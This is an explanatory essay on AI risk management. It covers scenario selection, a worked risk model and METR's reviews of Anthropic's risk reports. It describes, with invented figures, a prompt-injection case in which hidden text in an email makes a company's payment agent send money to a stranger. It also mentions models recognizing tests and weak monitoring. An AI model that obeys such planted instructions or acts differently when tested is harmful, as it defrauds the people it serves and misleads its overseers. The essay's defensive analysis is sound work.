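Managers who choose scenarios by instinct tend to choose similar ones. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that 12 of the 15 scenarios in a US national planning set were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that planners derived from them. Mengesha and colleagues suggest choosing a few ways in which scenarios can differ, then writing one scenario for every combination. Three differences with two options each would give eight scenarios.

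The wholesaler could ask whether there is an attacker, whether the loss is one large payment or many small ones, and whether anyone is at work when it starts. One of the eight combinations of answers would be a slow run of small errors over a holiday, which a security firm is unlikely to show in a filmed demonstration. The experiments on scenario planning suggest that this kind of variety broadens a discussion, but Mengesha and colleagues haven't shown that it leads to better decisions. They also prefer the more severe scenario when several fit the same combination, so the share of disasters in the set doesn't indicate how likely a disaster is.

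### From a story to a risk model

A scenario can still help planners estimate a probability, as long as the number itself is based on other evidence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modeling as two linked tasks. Planners first write out the steps from a hazard to a harm, including the safeguards that might stop it. They then use tests, incident records or structured expert judgment to estimate how likely each step is, given the steps before it. The paper criticizes developers for often measuring only what a model can do, which is just one of the inputs to a risk model.

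For a hidden instruction to pay a stranger, the wholesaler's model might look like this, with invented figures.

| Step in the scenario | Separate evidence | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such an instruction reaches the agent | None in 10,000 past tasks, plus the bank's advice | 1 a year | 0.1 to 10 a year |
| The agent obeys | The supplier's 300 runs | 8% | 4% to 16% |
| Nobody stops the payment | A test of the company's own checks | 20% | 5% to 80% |

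Multiplying the middle estimates gives 0.016 bad payments a year, or about one every 60 years. Multiplying the three upper ends gives 1.3 a year, but all three are unlikely to be that bad at once. Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a value from each range, multiplying them and repeating thousands of times. If the three uncertainties are independent, 90% of the results fall between about 0.001 and 0.25. Their average is about 0.06, well above the middle estimate, because a few combinations of high values pull it up. At $200,000 per fraud, the company would lose an average of roughly $12,000 a year.

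Most of the width still comes from the first row. The uncertainties may not be independent, since an email convincing enough to fool the agent may also fool a clerk.

Nobody has shown that companies with such a model make better decisions about AI agents. Touzet and colleagues point to the safety records of aviation and nuclear power, but those industries also improved for many other reasons and have far more accident data.

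### Outsiders who check the reasoning

People who build a risk model usually want a particular answer, so it helps if someone else checks whether the evidence supports that answer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes this check easier than most company statements do. It divides the case about misalignment into eight numbered claims and lists ways the case could fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than the company believes. The company rated misalignment risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

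In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker after seeing examples left out of the public version.

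The reasons for the rating matter even though the two sides agree on it. If the risk is low because of good safeguards, the rating might still hold for a somewhat stronger model, but if it is low because the current model has limited ability, the rating may no longer hold after the next release. The wholesaler's agent may likewise have a clean record only because no fraudulent invoice has reached it.

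METR had reached a similar verdict on the section about AI automating research in an earlier Anthropic report. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. That evidence included a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded METR. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

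Outside review has its own weaknesses. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, although it made no redactions. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on its word.

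More fundamentally, reviewers have no agreed method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" safety claims is premature because companies rarely make standardized claims that anyone could prove wrong. Consistent with this, METR's reviews show that outsiders can find weak arguments and a miscounted survey answer, but nobody can yet score METR's own estimate of the risk.

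### The wholesaler's one-page record

The wholesaler's claims are narrow enough to check. After the recording, the exercise and the supplier's tests, the managers could keep the following record. Its figures are invented, like those in the risk model.

| Entry | What the managers write |
|---|---|
| Claim | Hidden text in an email can make our agent pay a stranger. |
| Conditions | Current model version, our instructions and permissions, no human approval. Five wordings, fixed in advance and all reported. |
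| Denominator | 12 payments in 300 runs; 0 to 9 in 60, depending on the wording. Control condition, with the hidden text removed: 0 in 300. |
| How often it could arise here | No such text in 10,000 past tasks. Our guess is once a year, and it could be ten times higher or lower. |
| Private estimates of at least one fraud in the first year | Before the recording: 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 10%. After the recording and exercise: 5%, 10%, 20%, 20%, 40%. After the counts: 2%, 4%, 5%, 8%, 15%. |
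| Main disagreement | Whether our checks would catch a convincing forgery. IT will test this by March 1. |
| Decision | The agent may pay accounts we have paid before. A clerk approves every new or changed account, at a cost of about $4,000 a year. |
| What would reverse it | No hidden payment instructions in the next 100,000 tasks. The expected loss without the clerk would then be under $3,000 a year. |
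| When to repeat the tests | Whenever the supplier changes the model or we change its permissions. |

The middle estimate rose from 2% to 20% after the recording and exercise, then fell to 5% once the managers had the counts. If they had written down only the last figure, they would not have learned how strongly the story affected them. The 5% may be wrong, but the managers can explain what they based it on. They can also tell which entry to change if the bank reports a surge in such emails.

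Companies probably omit the entry on reversing the decision more often than any other. Without it, the clerk's approval could continue for years because nobody remembers why it began, or a new manager could drop it to save time. No study seems to have tested such records for AI agents, so this too is only a recommendation.

### Delay and false precision

These practices take time. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of their 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, because they ran out of working hours. The wholesaler can't run a three-round survey for every permission. If the agent saves $5,000 a month, delaying it for two months of testing costs $10,000 in lost savings, nearly as much as the expected annual loss from fraud. The managers could avoid most of that cost by starting with the restricted agent and running the tests while it is in use.

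Careful reporting may also put an honest supplier at a disadvantage, because a company that reports 12 payments in 300 runs looks worse than a competitor that shows a video of one successful run, unless buyers ask both for the same details. Publishing the wording that led to the payments would help criminals, but a supplier can publish the counts and show the wording only to customers who need it.

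Numbers can also make a guess look like a measurement. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to precise figures, and "0.016 a year" looks far more scientific than "once a year, perhaps ten times more or less", the guess it was mostly based on. When no good rate exists, the managers should write "unknown" and work out how high the risk would have to be to justify a precaution. The clerk costs $4,000 a year and a fraud would cost $200,000, so if the clerk stopped nearly all such frauds, the approval would pay for itself at a rate of one fraud every 50 years. The managers may be able to agree that the risk is above that level even if they can't agree on a more exact figure.
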